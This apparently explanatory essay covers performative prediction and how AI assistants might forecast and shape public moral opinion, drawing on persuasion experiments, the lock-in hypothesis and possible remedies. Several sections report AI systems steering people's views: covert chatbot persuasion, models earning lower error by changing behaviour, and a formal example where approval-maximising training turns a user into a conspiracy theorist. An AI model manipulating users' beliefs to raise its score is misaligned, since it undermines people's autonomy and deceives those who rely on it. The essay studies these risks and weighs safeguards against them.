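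Whether a published forecast comes true also depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a published forecast can come true even when no private forecast could have been correct. People who adopt whatever moral view they expect to become normal are trackers, so on a question where there are many of them, a forecaster could be accurate without knowing where opinion was heading.

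### Stable forecasts and accurate forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its use produced would give the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. They use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

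Their formulas also apply to a model that predicts whether individual people will say yes to a question. Suppose the chance of a yes is 70% when the model forecasts 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each extra point in the forecast. A forecast of 75% is then stable, because it makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83.3% makes the true chance only 76.7%, but it has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. The exaggerated forecast leads more people to say yes, which makes their answers more uniform and so easier to predict.

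Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its error: learning how people behave, and steering, which means changing how they behave. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it. A developer who retrains an assistant on each new survey could end up with such a model, and every survey would then confirm the assistant's view.

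Stability does not guarantee low error either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that several stable points can exist, as with the S-shaped response.

Perdomo proves that a forecast can match the true chances perfectly and still have the largest possible error. For example, suppose that any announced chance of a yes becomes the true chance. A forecast of 50% is then correct as a probability but doesn't help predict which answer will come, while a forecast of 100% would be right every time. "Optimal" in this work only means most accurate, so finding the optimal forecast does not settle which opinion an assistant ought to follow.

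### How far chatbots move opinion

Hearing that a view is spreading may persuade some people to adopt it. In 2013, some people who had come to support same-sex marriage told Pew that the shift was inevitable. They may be an example, but they made up less than 3% of the public, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

Unlike a published poll, an assistant can also argue with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of the time raised participants' agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original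 effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to use moral reframing, or making a case in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than simply telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, so its advantage seems to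 come from delivering more information. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

In these experiments, the researchers had people discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

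| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Moral subjects may come up even less often, since only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion. Users noticed the persuasion to some extent. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

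Someone who asks an assistant for moral advice gives it an opening that the covert chatbot mostly lacked. The effect on that person may be closer to the effect of the open conversation, though an assistant giving ordinary advice isn't instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI can change people's moral stances, but their own attitude studies, like the one by Velez and colleagues, measured opinions on policy.

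Even a modest effect could matter over decades if it lasted. Suppose one adult in twenty asks an assistant about a moral question each year, and the answers raise support among them by ten points. This adds half a point a year to national support, about twice the usual pace of change in the General Social Survey. If 40% of the accumulated effect lasts from each year to the next, the total gain levels off at 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.8 points. If all of it lasts, support rises by ten points in twenty years. A one-month follow-up is too short to show which case is closer to the truth.

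The risk of a self-fulfilling forecast is greatest where opinion is evenly divided, because an assistant that adopts the forecast majority view changes sides when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose support for a practice would be 50.5% without the assistant, and the assistant can move it by one point either way. Two different forecasts could then come true, since the assistant would argue against the practice after a forecast of 49.5%, lowering support to 49.5%, and in favour after a forecast of 51.5%, raising it to 51.5%. With an effect of one point, this can happen only if support would otherwise be between 49% and 51%, but with an effect of ten points the range is 40% to 60%.

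### When an AI system learns from people it has influenced

A forecast can fulfil itself without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to show that training can also reward an AI system for changing people's views. In the model, how a person evaluates the AI system's actions depends on their current state of mind, which the system can alter.

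One of their examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences. Showing him more scores +100 each time by his new ones. After three the total is +100, so an AI system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for an AI system and find a weakness in each:

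| Target | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Approval by the person's final views | Rewards any influence that the person ends up endorsing |
| Approval by the person's initial views | Can entrench those views and ignore later changes of mind |
| Approval by the views the person would have held without AI | Rules out improving on those views, and can still reward unwanted influence |
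| Approval at each moment, as long as views change just as they would without AI | May allow the AI system to do almost nothing |
| Approval at the next step only | Still rewards quick manipulation |
| Approval by one chosen set of views | Someone has to choose the set |
| Only what every possible version of the person prefers to having no AI | May rule out any action |

Scoring an assistant by its agreement with the public of 2040 is one way of approving it based on the views people end up holding. The assistant can earn a perfect score by forecasting those views correctly or by persuading the public to agree with it. ProgressGym's PG-Coevolve task rewarded this influence directly, by scoring how closely simulated people matched later values after an AI model had helped to train them.

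Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows how people's preferences will change. They therefore show that a target can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The model also describes one person, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could adapt it to the changing preferences of a whole society.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models a group of people who each gather noisy evidence about an unknown quantity and tell an AI system their current beliefs. The AI system combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. They become more confident, the AI system learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle continues.

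What happens next depends on

number of users × the AI system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI system

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief full weight. If the product is above 1, repetition outweighs new evidence and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. If it is 1 or less, the group finds the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is exactly 1. At 0.11 it is 1.21, so old beliefs gain 21% in weight with every round trip. With a million users, trust of 0.001 each way would be enough to reach the threshold, but the researchers point out that people tend to trust each source less in a larger group.

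The researchers also simulated the loop using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano, which played both 100 agents and an "authority" that could see all their opinions. The agents consulted the authority repeatedly, and on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, since one model played every part and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority.

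The study's real-world data are 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. Among the most active users, variety was lower on all six measures after updates, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

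The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Their measure also tracks which concepts users mentioned, not users' opinions about those concepts. People could write about a narrower set of moral subjects and still disagree as much as before.

The theorem is also hard to apply to moral opinion because it assumes a true value that the group can miss, and no survey measures that value on a moral question. A group that had locked in an error would look the same in polls as one that had reasoned its way to agreement. Forecasts would be very accurate in either case, because opinion would have stopped moving.

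### Possible remedies

One remedy is to forecast what people would think without the AI and train the assistant on that. The forecast can never be scored, because a public without the AI can't be surveyed. The obvious starting point is attitude data from before chatbots became popular, but it goes out of date, and events unrelated to AI may also have changed opinion since. For example, extending the trend in support for same-sex marriage up to 2022 gives a figure about 12 points above Gallup's 2026 result, and it would be rash to attribute that gap to chatbots.

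Comparing people who use AI heavily with people who hardly use it avoids relying on an old trend. But the two groups need to be alike in other respects, and they seldom will be if one is older or more religious. People who avoid AI also talk to friends who use it and read text it wrote. As AI spreads, the comparison group becomes smaller and more unusual. If 95% of adults used AI, a survey of 22,000 people, as large as PRRI's, would include about 1,100 who did not. The margin of error for that group alone would be three points, too wide to detect an effect of one point.

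Companies could instead randomly give users different versions of an assistant, much as Velez and colleagues did. This experiment would still work when everyone uses AI, but it would only compare one assistant with another, not show what people would think without one. The experiment would also need to be large. The standard error for the covert effect on the monthly payment was 1.36 points with 2,566 people. Reducing it to half a point, to distinguish a one-point effect from chance, would take about 19,000 people. Even then, users in different groups would influence one another, which would hide part of the effect.

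Another approach is to avoid rewarding the assistant for moving opinion. A developer could fix the target before releasing the assistant and ignore any later agreement that the assistant may have caused. Training would then not reward persuasion, but the assistant could still change minds by giving millions of people the same answer. The developer must also find human raters whose judgments the assistant has not shaped. Once nearly everyone uses AI, new ratings will carry some of its influence back into training. Keeping the old ratings avoids that, but it holds the assistant to views that people may have had good reason to abandon.

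Presenting several views would weaken the push towards the forecast majority. Velez and colleagues have some evidence that balance makes a difference. In another part of their study, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account. Those given the favourable account were 0.168 standard deviations more positive afterwards than those given the balanced one, and 0.101 more positive three weeks later.

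Somebody still has to decide which views an assistant includes and how fully it explains them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so an answer that gives one side ten more claims than the other might favour that side by three points. If nearly everyone relies on a few assistants, a view that all of them leave out could disappear from public debate, and later surveys showing little support for it would then seem to justify leaving it out.

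Outsiders can check what AI assistants say. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly asking a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers have become more political. These audits need no comparison group, so they would work even if everyone used AI. They could show that an assistant had begun to favour the forecast majority view, but not how many people it had persuaded.
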